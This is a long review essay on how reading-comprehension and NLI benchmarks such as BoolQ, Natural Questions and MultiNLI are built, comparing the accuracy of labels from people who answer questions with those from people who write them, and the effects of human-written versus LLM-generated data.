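Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a benchmark for a general skill, such as understanding paragraphs from Wikipedia, has to test the full range of abilities that skill involves. In their view, even a clean sample of search queries would fall short, because people mostly ask a search product what they think it can answer, as Rogers and colleagues also noted. A model could therefore score highly on these queries without having the abilities that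 users doubt the product has.

A sample of queries also goes out of date as products improve and people begin to ask for more. BoolQ's questions reflect what people expected of Google in the late 2010s.

Bowman and Dahl object to treating natural questions as a complete test of understanding. They don't conclude that annotators should write the questions instead. They consider standard crowdsourcing, as in SNLI and SQuAD, poor at producing difficult examples, because it yields many repetitive, easy ones.

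Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that Natural Questions is a better benchmark because solving natural questions has "genuine utility". Clark, Lee and colleagues make a similar case for BoolQ. They warn that engineering questions to be difficult, for instance by requiring several steps of reasoning or deleting easy examples, risks producing models with no obvious use outside the benchmark.

This reply is strong if the aim is to build a better search engine, since failures on common queries affect many people. It doesn't answer Bowman and Dahl's point about general understanding, because a skill can matter even if search queries rarely require it. BoolQ's filters also weaken the reply, because a system for real users has to handle the short queries, mistaken assumptions and unanswerable questions that the filters remove.

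## Are the labels better when annotators only answer?

A crowdworker who writes a contradiction for MultiNLI starts from the label. The instructions ask for a sentence that is definitely incorrect, so the label is right if the worker follows them. A BoolQ annotator has to judge whether an article answers a question "yes" or "no". On the face of it, this should make the labels worse, because the question and the article were written by different people, none of whom was trying to produce a clear case.

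Clark, Lee and colleagues expect the opposite, but they give this half of their claim only a few words, right after arguing that noticing a subtle inference is easier than inventing one. They most plausibly mean that answering gives better labels for a given amount of inference. Someone trying to write a question whose answer is only implied may write one that the article doesn't answer even by implication. An annotator who only answers can reject an unclear question before seeing the article, and can mark a clear one as unanswerable if the article doesn't contain the information.

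### How accurate are BoolQ's labels?

Three of BoolQ's authors answered 110 randomly chosen questions themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators' labels matched the agreed answers 90% of the time. Of the 11 mismatches, six were ambiguous or debatable and five were errors where the annotator misunderstood the passage. The authors considered this good enough to rely on one annotator per question, which let them collect a larger dataset.

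With only 110 questions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and the true rate of clear errors from about 2% to 10%. Clark, Lee and colleagues also don't report how often the three authors disagreed before their discussion, which would have shown how many questions are debatable even where the label matched.

Two later groups had people answer BoolQ questions again. To get a human score for SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues trained crowdworkers on examples from each task and kept those who scored at or above the median. They had five of these workers answer each of 100 test questions and took the majority answer. Rosenthal and colleagues had five annotators each answer the same set of about 250 questions.

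| Who answered again | Questions | Answers that differed from BoolQ's label |
|---|---|---|
| Three of BoolQ's authors, after discussion | 110 | 10% |
| Majority of five trained crowdworkers | 100 | 11% |
| Majority of five annotators (Rosenthal and colleagues) | about 250 | 6.5% |

The last figure counts only switches between "yes" and "no", and leaves out questions that annotators found unanswerable. The three results agree well given the small samples, and suggest that careful readers would reject roughly one in every 10 to 15 BoolQ labels. Many more questions have evidence on both sides. In 16% of the questions that all five annotators answered, one annotator marked a sentence as supporting "yes" and another marked a sentence as supporting "no".

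Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, list some BoolQ labels they consider wrong or ambiguous. One is plainly wrong, because it answers "yes" to whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel, when the passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. Another label implies that a football player can be substituted twice, although the passage only covers how many substitutions a team may make.

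Other items on the list are harder to judge. Declerck and colleagues see no evidence for the answer "yes" to whether a redback spider's bite can kill you. But the passage states that nobody has died directly from a bite since an antivenom arrived in 1956, which suggests that people had died before. BoolQ was meant to contain this kind of implied answer, and three researchers could easily disagree about it. The list is hand-picked, so it gives no error rate.

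### What does a score above 90% mean?

Suppose that 90% of the labels are right, and that a model's mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators' mistakes. A model that gives the right answer with probability a then has an expected score of:

score = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

The second term is there because a model gets credit when it answers a mislabelled yes/no question wrongly. A perfect model scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, so a five-point difference in ability becomes a four-point difference in score. No one who answers from the passages can expect to score above 90%.

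In 2023, the five best systems on the SuperGLUE leaderboard scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on BoolQ. The labels may be somewhat more accurate than estimated, since 94% is within the margin of error. Or the systems may have learned from the training data how BoolQ's annotators tend to decide doubtful cases, which would raise their scores without improving their reading comprehension. We can't tell these explanations apart with 110 relabelled questions.

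The same scores are often described as superhuman because they exceed the human baseline of 89.0%. Declerck and colleagues object that the people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. With a sample that small, the human score could be between about 81% and 94%. When five trained people outvote one annotator, the annotator may well be wrong, so the human score also partly reflects errors in the labels.

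### Twenty-five answers to the same question

Natural Questions examined its labels much more closely. The study took 139 examples for which an annotator had found a long answer, meaning a paragraph, table or list that answers the question. Four of the paper's authors, who had also prepared the annotation guidelines, judged each answer independently and then met to agree on a verdict. An answer was "correct" if it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt, and "wrong" if there was no convincing evidence for it. A third category covered answers that would satisfy a reasonable person but that another reasonable person could question. The four did the same for short answers, such as a name or a date.

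| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues add the first two rows together and report a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. They argue that a debatable answer is still very useful to the person who asked. That is reasonable for a search engine, but it makes their 90% a different measure from BoolQ's 90%, which counts six debatable cases as mismatches and would be about 95% without them. Natural Questions annotators also have a harder task, because they have to pick the right part of a page as well as understand it.

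These verdicts cover only the answers that annotators gave, but an annotator can also miss an answer or decide that the page doesn't have one. To study this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 24 more annotations for each of the 139 examples. When more than 80% of the 25 annotators found an answer on the page, the original answer was nearly always correct. When fewer than 20% did, it tended to be wrong. In between, most of the disagreement came from cases that the experts also considered debatable, which suggests that much of it comes from the questions and not from carelessness.

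Annotators who agreed that there was an answer sometimes marked it in different places. When asked what a light bulb's filament is made of, they picked seven different passages that mention tungsten. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the heart's right ventricle, they gave 11 distinct short answers, all correct. Fourteen people chose "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, six chose a more precise answer that named the valve and the arteries, and five decided that no short answer was adequate. These are extreme cases. On average, the most popular long answer accounted for 83% of the long answers given, and the most popular short answer for 64% of the short ones.

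### The rule of two in five

Because one person's answer is so unreliable a guide to what others would accept, Natural Questions has five annotations for each development and test question. Its scoring rule has two parts:

- If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, the model must answer too, and its answer must match one of theirs.
- If fewer than two gave an answer, the model must reply that there is none.

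Suppose two annotators choose paragraph A, one chooses paragraph B and two find no answer. Because three annotators found an answer, a model gets credit for choosing A or B but not for replying "no answer". If only one annotator chooses A and the other four find no answer, the model gets credit only for replying "no answer", even if A is right.

The threshold of two leans towards answering. Take a debatable question for which 40% of all annotators would give an answer. The chance that at least two of five do so is:

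1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 1 − 0.078 − 0.259 = 0.66

Most annotators would find no answer to this question, but the rule requires an answer two times in three. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that a model should answer whenever at least 31% of annotators would, assuming that those who answer all choose the same passage. They justify this low threshold with the examples that were annotated by 25 people. Where at least 40% of annotators had found an answer, 114 of the 122 original answers were correct or debatable. In the other 17 examples, where fewer than 40% had, more than a third of the original answers were wrong.

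The rule also explains why a single annotator scores poorly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set aside five of the 25 annotations as the reference and pooled the other 20 into a "super-annotator". It gives the most common answer, or none if fewer than eight of the 20 annotators found one.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, one annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, 20 annotators pooled | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
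| Short answers, one annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, 20 annotators pooled | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Pooling improves recall the most. Someone working alone often decides that a debatable question has no answer, when pooled annotations would show that eight or more people accept one. The 14-point gap in F1 for long answers therefore reflects what one person's judgment leaves out more than it reflects bad work.

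BoolQ lacks this protection because each label, even in the development and test sets, is one person's judgment. It therefore tests any advantage of answering over writing with the least reliable kind of answer-only labels.

### The answers that annotators miss

TyDi QA, whose question writers hadn't seen the answers, offers another check. Trained linguists judged 200 examples in Finnish and Russian from its development set:

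| What the annotator recorded | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| The article has no answer | 85% |
| This passage answers the question | 92% |
| This is the shortest satisfactory answer | 93% |

When annotators gave an answer, it was nearly always right. Their "no answer" labels were less reliable, and all the errors were answers they had overlooked. They overlooked answers in articles of under 1,000 words as well as in long ones, so length can't be the whole explanation. Clark, Choi and colleagues suspect that some answers are harder to match to their questions. If they are right, annotators are most likely to miss the answers in the subtlest examples, which counts against the idea that having annotators only answer questions brings more inference into a dataset.

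TyDi QA has three annotations for each evaluation question and requires systems to answer if at least two annotators found an answer. This corrects for one annotator missing an answer, but not for two missing it. It also helps with ordinary mistakes. Asked when the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title, two annotators correctly chose 1997, but the third chose 2001, which stood out in a long list of years.

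The check covers only two of the 11 languages. A second group of annotators verified the questions and short answers in the evaluation data for every language except Finnish and one other, so accuracy could be higher in the verified languages.

Clark, Choi and colleagues asked whether each answer was correct rather than whether annotators agreed, because a question can have more than one correct answer. They found a yes/no question for which both "yes" and "no" were acceptable. Rosenthal and colleagues re-examined 127 of TyDi QA's yes/no questions. A majority of annotators reversed the original answer in 5.5% of them, and in 27% different annotators marked evidence for opposite answers.

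### Questions with more than one right answer

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens with search queries. They took 14,042 questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions and had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. For each answer, the workers rewrote the question so that only that answer fitted. In the development and test sets, two people did this for each question, and a third checked their work unless the two had given identical answers.

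More than half of the questions had several answers (51% in the development set and 56% in the test set). One was when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. Another was how many career sacks the American footballer Clay Matthews has, but two players, a father and son, have that name. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was a description that could fit two events, such as an informal and a legal wedding in *Grey's Anatomy*.

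Annotators for Natural Questions were supposed to reject ambiguous questions, but they had to decide before seeing the page. The Harry Potter question looks clear until a reader finds both dates. Someone writing it from a passage that mentions both could have added "in cinemas".

The share of questions found to be ambiguous depends on how hard annotators look. Min and colleagues' AmbigQA workers often ran several searches and read several pages, while the original annotators had one page each. Even so, the AmbigQA workers didn't always find the same answers, and one worker's answers scored an F1 of 60.8 against another's. Min and colleagues' own answers came much closer to the checked version, with an F1 of 89.0 on a sample of 50.

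A model's correct answer can count as wrong. Min and colleagues calculate that two annotators' short answers to the same test question match only 49.2% of the time. Some of those mismatches are trivial, because the comparison requires identical text and counts "lungs" and "to the lungs" as different answers.

BoolQ avoids part of the problem by tying each question to one passage and allowing only two answers, but the questions can still be vague. For example, the question of whether there is "a difference between doves and pigeons" is labeled "no", but the answer depends on whether the asker means everyday speech or ornithology, and the passage describes usage in both as inconsistent.

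### Do written questions have better labels?

The best evidence on written questions is in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025). They wanted "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%. Their 15 sources included three reading-comprehension datasets with written questions: SQuAD 2.0; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two texts; and DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. They gave several language models 250 questions from each dataset and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

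In each dataset, only four to six of the 250 questions had a wrong official answer, 16 out of 750 in total. But the researchers removed 41 to 86 questions per dataset as badly written, 193 in total, or about a quarter. Both counts are minimums, because the researchers would not have inspected a flawed question if every model matched the official answer.

Some of the wrong answers are slips that any annotator could make. In DROP, the answer given for the number of days between 29 September and 10 October is 12, and in HotpotQA, the answer to a question about which river an animal bathes in is "Buffalo". Most of the removed questions are too open to have a definite list of answers, such as what an edict did for the Huguenots in France. SQuAD 2.0 has another problem because its workers had to write questions that the passage doesn't answer. One of them apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an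 existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

About 2% of these written questions have a wrong answer, compared with about 5% of BoolQ's in the BoolQ paper's check. This fits the idea that people who write a question with the answer in front of them know what the answer is. However, the BoolQ figure is based on five errors, and the 2% excludes questions that Vendrow and colleagues removed as badly written. They might have counted a debatable BoolQ case as a badly written question, and they had good reason to be strict because they wanted every mistake on the remaining questions to be the model's.

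The format of the answers also complicates a comparison, because an open question can have many more acceptable answers than a yes/no question. But yes/no questions can still be ambiguous. Vendrow and colleagues also examined 600 yes/no questions about images and removed 352 of them, such as one asking whether the people in a photo know each other. They dropped both questions in a pair if either was ambiguous, which inflates that number.

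None of the 15 was a dataset of search queries, so this audit doesn't show how BoolQ would have done under the same rules. Vania and colleagues compared agreement on written and paired examples in NLI, but none of these reading-comprehension audits includes an equivalent comparison.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that answering gives better labels in general. In both designs, clear errors are uncommon, but a large share of the questions is open to dispute. The narrower claim, that answering gives better labels for questions that need subtle inference, remains untested. Testing it would require asking annotators to write "implicit" and "missing mention" questions and measuring how many readers accept the intended answers.

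It's also debatable whether disagreement is a defect. Declerck and colleagues argue that people can differ for good reasons, such as an underspecified question or different background knowledge, and that assuming a single correct answer is often an oversimplification. On that view, the disagreement over the right ventricle is information about the question, which is lost in a dataset with one label per question.

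### What does an answer cost?

Each annotation in the training set of Natural Questions took 80 seconds, and only 49% of the questions got a long answer, so each answered question took about 163 seconds of work. SQuAD's pace of five questions in four minutes comes to 48 seconds for each question with its answer. Annotators also waste less work when they write the questions, because nearly every question they write comes with an answer.

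The gap in annotation time is larger for the evaluation data. Each Natural Questions evaluation question has five annotations at 80 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. In SQuAD, at least two more workers answered each evaluation question at a suggested 24 seconds per answer, bringing the total to about 96 seconds. However, the SQuAD figures are the pace workers were asked to keep, while the Natural Questions figure is the time annotators actually took.

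Most of the extra time probably goes into searching. *PolQA* (Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk, 2022) compared two ways of matching 7,000 Polish quiz questions with Wikipedia passages. In one, annotators searched freely for up to five passages that answered the question. In the other, software picked five candidates and annotators only judged whether each was relevant.

| | Searching freely | Checking given passages |
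|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 75.5 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Time per question | 376 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Precision | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Recall | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Question words that also appear in the relevant passages | 35.6% | 51.5% |

Checking was more than five times as fast and about equally accurate. A question-answering system trained on the checked data did slightly better overall, with 53.2% of its answers correct compared with 51.5%.

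The software began by matching words, so a benchmark built this way would lose some of the low word overlap between question and passage that makes natural questions attractive (last row). Rybak and colleagues guarded against this by evaluating their systems only on freely found passages.

Checking BoolQ's labels would take much less work than collecting them did, because each question already has its passage. Four more answers for each of the 6,515 development and test questions would make 26,060 judgments, or about 100 hours of work at the speed of PolQA's annotators. PolQA's passages are short and its questions came with known answers, so a minute per judgment may be more realistic for BoolQ, or about 430 hours in total. The four new annotators would usually all disagree with a wrong label, while a debatable question would usually split the five votes more closely.

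## What happened when writing and judging were tested side by side?

Two studies from 2020 come closest to a direct test, and both used natural language inference instead of questions. Vania and colleagues paid crowdworkers either to write hypotheses or to label pairs of existing sentences. Bowman and colleagues had all their annotators write, but compared free writing with four kinds of guided writing. Both teams concluded that free writing gives the best training data.

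### Writing against pairing on the same budget

For their written datasets, Vania and colleagues followed MultiNLI's instructions. For the paired datasets, software supplied both sentences and the worker only chose the label. One method looked for similar sentences:

1. Turn every sentence in a news archive or in Wikipedia into a list of 300 numbers based on its words.
2. Pick a sentence at random and retrieve the 1,000 sentences with the closest numbers.
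3. Score each of these on what it shares with the first sentence, such as words, subjects and names, and on whether both come from the same month (news) or the same article (Wikipedia).
4. Keep the pairs with the highest scores.

The closest matches alone would have contained too few entailments, so the team adjusted the scoring until an existing NLI model predicted the three labels about equally often.

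The other method started from a collection of 135 million matched sentences from Wikipedias in different languages. Some pairs are translations of each other, and others were written independently about the same thing. Software translated the German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech sentence into English. The resulting two English sentences could be anything from paraphrases to unrelated statements.

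| Dataset | Pay per example | Training examples | Agreement with the gold label | Word overlap in entailments | Word overlap in contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | $0.40 | 2,734 | 78.7% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| Written, Wikipedia | $0.30 | 2,740 | 76.4% | 31.2% | 23.4% |
| Similar sentences, news | $0.175 | 6,627 | 72.9% | 46.6% | 21.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | $0.15 | 6,174 | 74.1% | 52.7% | 31.7% |
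| Translated, Wikipedia | $0.15 | 6,189 | 72.8% | 41.3% | 20.0% |

Annotators were meant to earn $15 an hour, which implies 72 to 96 seconds to write a hypothesis and 36 to 42 seconds to label a pair. The same budget ($1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia) therefore bought about twice as many paired examples as written ones.

To measure agreement, the team had five people label each of 250 test examples per dataset and took the majority label as gold. Individual workers agreed with the gold label slightly less often on the paired sentences. This is evidence against the idea that people who only judge give better labels, but the gap is small, and with so few examples some of it could be chance. The choice of workers seems to matter more, since the same writing instructions had produced 88.7% agreement in MultiNLI, which used different workers.

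### One clue in place of another

In the written datasets, the familiar giveaways "never", "no" and "any" were among the words most typical of contradictions, with a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of up to 1.18 for "never". In the paired datasets, no negation word was near the top of the list. Among the similar Wikipedia sentences, the words most typical of contradictions were "census" and "population", probably because sentences that give population figures for different places or years tend to conflict.

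But word overlap predicts the label much better in the paired data. In the pairs of similar news sentences, entailments share 47% of their words and contradictions share 22%, compared with 24% and 18% in the news examples that annotators wrote. A model can therefore identify many of the paired entailments just by counting shared words. One such pair is two nearly identical news sentences about the company that owned Burger King.

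Hypothesis-only models can't detect this clue. They scored close to chance on the paired data, but the datasets were probably too small for this result to be informative. A hypothesis-only model scored 32% even on the written Wikipedia examples, no better than guessing among three labels.

### What the models learned

Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on nine test sets: their own five, MultiNLI's, and three from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators tried to write examples that a model would get wrong. Six of the nine have written hypotheses. The published results are more mixed when averaged separately for the new written and paired test sets than when averaged overall.

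| Training data | Two new written test sets | Three paired test sets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 77.8% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 75.6% | 60.6% | 53.6% |
| Similar sentences, news | 54.7% | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 62.4% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 51.7% | 62.0% | 48.7% |
| 3,000 examples from MultiNLI | 70.2% | 64.1% | 56.2% |

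Models generally did best on tests built the same way as their training data, but those trained on the MultiNLI sample did about as well on the paired tests as those trained on paired data. Written data has the higher overall average partly because most of the tests contain written hypotheses. Still, models trained on paired data lost much more on written tests than models trained on written data lost on paired ones. Models trained on paired data also scored only about 65% on paired tests, which Vania and colleagues take as a sign of noisier labels.

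The team also tried each dataset as a first training set before five SuperGLUE tasks that have little training data of their own (BoolQ was not among them). The figures are changes in the average score, in points, compared with no first training set:

| First training set | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Written, news | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Written, Wikipedia | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Similar sentences, news | −3.9 | +0.5 |
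| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | −3.7 | +0.6 |

The paired data clearly hurt RoBERTa's performance, but the method of collection made no difference with BERT. The −5.3 also comes largely from one task with only about 100 evaluation examples, on which the score fell by 16 points. Without that task and another of about the same size, RoBERTa's score falls by 1.8 to 3.3 points with the three paired datasets and rises by 0.1 to 0.7 with the written ones.

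Written data did better with the stronger model, even though the same money bought twice as many paired examples. Some of the paired examples were poor in ways that careful judging couldn't fix. In one translated pair, Marcus Claudius abducts "her" on the way to school in one sentence and kidnaps "him" in the other, because the translation software got the pronoun wrong.

### Free writing against guided writing

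Bowman and colleagues hired 19 professional annotators and collected 8,500 training examples with each of five methods, all based on Wikipedia:

- **Free writing:** read one sentence and write a hypothesis for each label, as in MultiNLI.
- **Paragraph:** do the same after reading a whole paragraph.
- **Edit the premise:** start from three copies of the sentence and change each to fit its label.
- **Edit another sentence:** start from copies of a similar sentence that software has found.
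- **Contrast:** read two similar sentences, then write one statement that is true only of the first and one that is false only of the first.

All five methods took three to four minutes per prompt, although the team had expected editing to save time and reading a paragraph to add it. The contrast method produced two examples per prompt instead of three, because the team found no intuitive way to ask for neutral ones.

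| Method | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Average on SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | Average on SuperGLUE, XLNet | BoolQ, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 | 84.3% |
| Free writing | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 | 84.4% |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 | 84.7% |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 | 83.0% |
| Edit another sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 | 84.2% |
| Contrast | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 | 66.3 | 84.1% |

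Having annotators edit the premise removed most of the clues, since people who start from a finished sentence have less need for stock phrases. The hypothesis-only model's lead over guessing fell from roughly 25 points to 7. The link between negation and contradiction also largely disappeared, and no equally strong link replaced it.

Models trained first on freely written data nevertheless did best on other tasks. The order was the same with XLNet, a model of a different design, though the gaps were smaller. With RoBERTa, at least two-thirds of each gap comes from the two SuperGLUE tasks that have only about 100 evaluation examples each, so it is safer to conclude that the other methods were no better than free writing than that they were worse. None of the five datasets changed RoBERTa's BoolQ score by more than 1.3 points. Training first on the full MultiNLI, which gave the best BoolQ results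 in 2019, added one point.

### How much does this say about BoolQ?

These results count against the idea that judging existing text is better in itself, because Vania and colleagues found no clear evidence of higher agreement, better transfer or fewer clues overall in their paired data.

The argument in BoolQ relies on questions that people really asked, as well as on judging. The pairing experiment had no such questions. Software chose the second sentence because it resembled the first, which produced high word overlap, one of the things natural questions are supposed to avoid. The experiment therefore separates judging from writing but doesn't test the effect of using natural questions.

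Bowman and colleagues' study is less relevant to the claim because it is about how to get better writing, and its annotators wrote or edited every hypothesis. Neither team sorted its examples by the reasoning they require, so neither study tests whether having annotators judge instead of write produces examples that require more inference.

### Good training data and good test data

Both studies mainly measured how useful the data is for training, while the argument for BoolQ concerns testing. Bowman and colleagues collected no test set. They suggest that their guided methods may suit evaluation data, and they call the clues left by free writing a tolerable side effect of the creativity that makes such writing good for training.

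The two uses have different requirements. Bowman and Dahl want a test on which only models with the skill being tested can score close to humans. They also want reliable labels, enough examples to detect real differences between models, and no reward for harmful social biases. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. BoolQ's test set is large enough to detect the first improvement but far too small for the second.

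Training data can fall short on several of these points and still be useful. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, had language models generate 685,000 NLI examples and their labels. When three of the researchers labelled a sample, their majority label matched the generated one only 80% of the time. A perfect model would therefore score only about 80% if the dataset were used as a test. But on a collection of 11 fact-checking and similar tasks, a small model trained on this data scored 8.6 points higher than one trained on MultiNLI, and a large model scored 3.0 points higher. The dataset's size doesn't explain the gain, because a sample as large as MultiNLI worked about as well.

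MultiNLI shows the same split between the two uses. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, examined 29 test sets with a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly as:

p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and γ is the chance of guessing right. Take a yes/no question with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0. A model of ability 0 gets it right 75% of the time and a model of ability 4 gets it right 99% of the time, so the question can hardly distinguish the stronger model from an even better one.

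By this measure, SNLI and MultiNLI were already of little use for testing the best models of 2021, although MultiNLI was still a good source of training data. Paid annotators wrote the questions in SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, which were among the sets with the most difficult examples. However, all the models failed on about 16% of NewsQA's examples, and some of those probably have bad labels.

### What if a language model writes the pairs?

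Vania and colleagues ended by suggesting that a language model such as GPT-3 could generate the pairs, and warned that this might add biases that are hard to diagnose. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, tried it with people as the judges:

1. They picked MultiNLI examples on which RoBERTa had wavered during training, and grouped each with four similar examples that had the same label.
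2. GPT-3 read the group and wrote new pairs of the same kind.
3. Software kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair, and could also revise or discard it.

People revised only 3.5% of the resulting 107,885 examples. In early trials, workers who revised more freely often put back the clues known from earlier datasets.

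RoBERTa scored higher on all eight outside test sets when trained on this dataset than when trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. The gain was 11 points on a test set that targets reliance on word overlap, 9 on ANLI, and under 2 on a test set made from Natural Questions. A model given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on this dataset, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. However, a model given only the premise scored 42.9%, which suggests that the premises hint at the labels. This can't happen in MultiNLI because each of its premises appears with all three labels.

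This is the best evidence for judging. It suggests that the pairing experiment failed because of its pairs, and that people who only label can produce excellent training data when given good material. But crowdworkers wrote the examples that GPT-3 imitated, and the selection favoured difficult ones. No control group wrote new hypotheses for equally difficult cases, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging either.

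Replacing the human writer with a language model doesn't help if the instructions stay the same. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A model that saw only the hypotheses labelled the results correctly 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the human-written examples. About a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, for example. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI. The clues that give away the label seem to come from the task of writing a sentence to fit it, whether a person or a model does the writing.

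Changing the instructions makes a difference, even for recent models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had two language models write new examples, some in MultiNLI's style and some under rules that barred known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. The researchers then tested eight other language models on the examples with every noun deleted, which should make many of them impossible to solve. All eight kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples. The examples were new, so the models can't have memorised them.

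### Generated questions as a test

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) rebuilt parts of DROP and CondaQA, two reading-comprehension datasets with written questions. CondaQA tests understanding of negation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, and the researchers removed the invalid ones. People who compared the two versions without knowing their origin liked the generated questions slightly better on average, because those questions followed the guidelines more closely.

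The generated questions were also much easier. On DROP, all five models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on them than on the human-written questions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o came last of the five on the human-written questions, with 69.8%, and first on the generated ones, with 84.1%. A generated benchmark that changes the models' ranking this much is a poor substitute for the human-written one, even if each question looks valid.

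Low scores don't guarantee a good test either. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models scored lower overall on 89 pairs written by GPT-4 than on pairs written by people. But mathematicians agreed with only 83% of GPT-4's labels, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct.

All these comparisons leave out questions that people ask for their own reasons. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) comes closer by comparing 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty's information system with 322 queries that students supplied in a survey. The students' queries averaged 6.8 words, against 15.7 for the generated questions, and concentrated on a few administrative topics, though some covered subjects missing from the generated set. Search systems that did well on the generated questions did substantially worse on the students' queries.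 Choosing a system by its results on the generated set would have meant picking one up to eight times slower than the fastest, for a feature that helped only with long questions. Because the students were responding to a survey, their queries may not match what they would type unprompted.

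## Can annotators be led to write questions that need inference?

SQuAD's crowdworkers had less than a minute for each question, which left little time to plan one that needs inference. Dataset builders have since tried to get subtler questions by training the writers, having them compete against a model, giving them long texts, asking them to imagine someone who wants to know the answer, or using experts instead. These methods can make questions harder, but it is less clear that they make questions require more inference, because a tempting wrong option, a very long text or an obscure fact can also make a question hard.

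### Training the writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*, assigned crowdworkers at random to four groups. Everyone wrote two multiple-choice questions per passage, with four options each and instructions to make the wrong options tempting. The groups differed in what else they did:

- **Baseline:** nothing else.
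- **Explanations:** workers also explained what reasoning each question needed.
- **Expert feedback:** workers took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds. Three researchers graded a sample of each worker's questions for clarity, creativity, tempting wrong options and how closely someone would have to read. The workers got feedback, and the top 80% went on to the next round.
- **Crowd feedback:** the same, except that other crowdworkers took over the grading after the first round.

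For about 470 questions per group, the writer and four other people voted on the answer, and six more people answered to provide a human score. Every column of the table except the last covers only the questions on which all five voters agreed. The last column covers all of each group's questions and shows how often RoBERTa chose the correct answer when given only the passage and the options. Random guessing would give 25%.

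| Group | People | RoBERTa | Gap (points) | Gap for UnifiedQA, a stronger model | RoBERTa without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9% |
| Explanations | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9% |
| Crowd feedback | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7% |
| Expert feedback | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0% |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between people and both models and also left fewer clues. Asking annotators for explanations did not widen the gap. Nearly half of the explanations in a sample were copies or near-copies of others, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

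The doubling depends on leaving out disputed questions, though. All five voters agreed on 71% of the baseline group's questions but only 58% of the expert-feedback group's. With disputed questions included, the gap between people and UnifiedQA was about the same for both groups (3.3 and 3.0 points), because people also made more mistakes on the trained writers' questions. Training therefore produced both more questions that people disagree about and more that are clear to people but hard for models.

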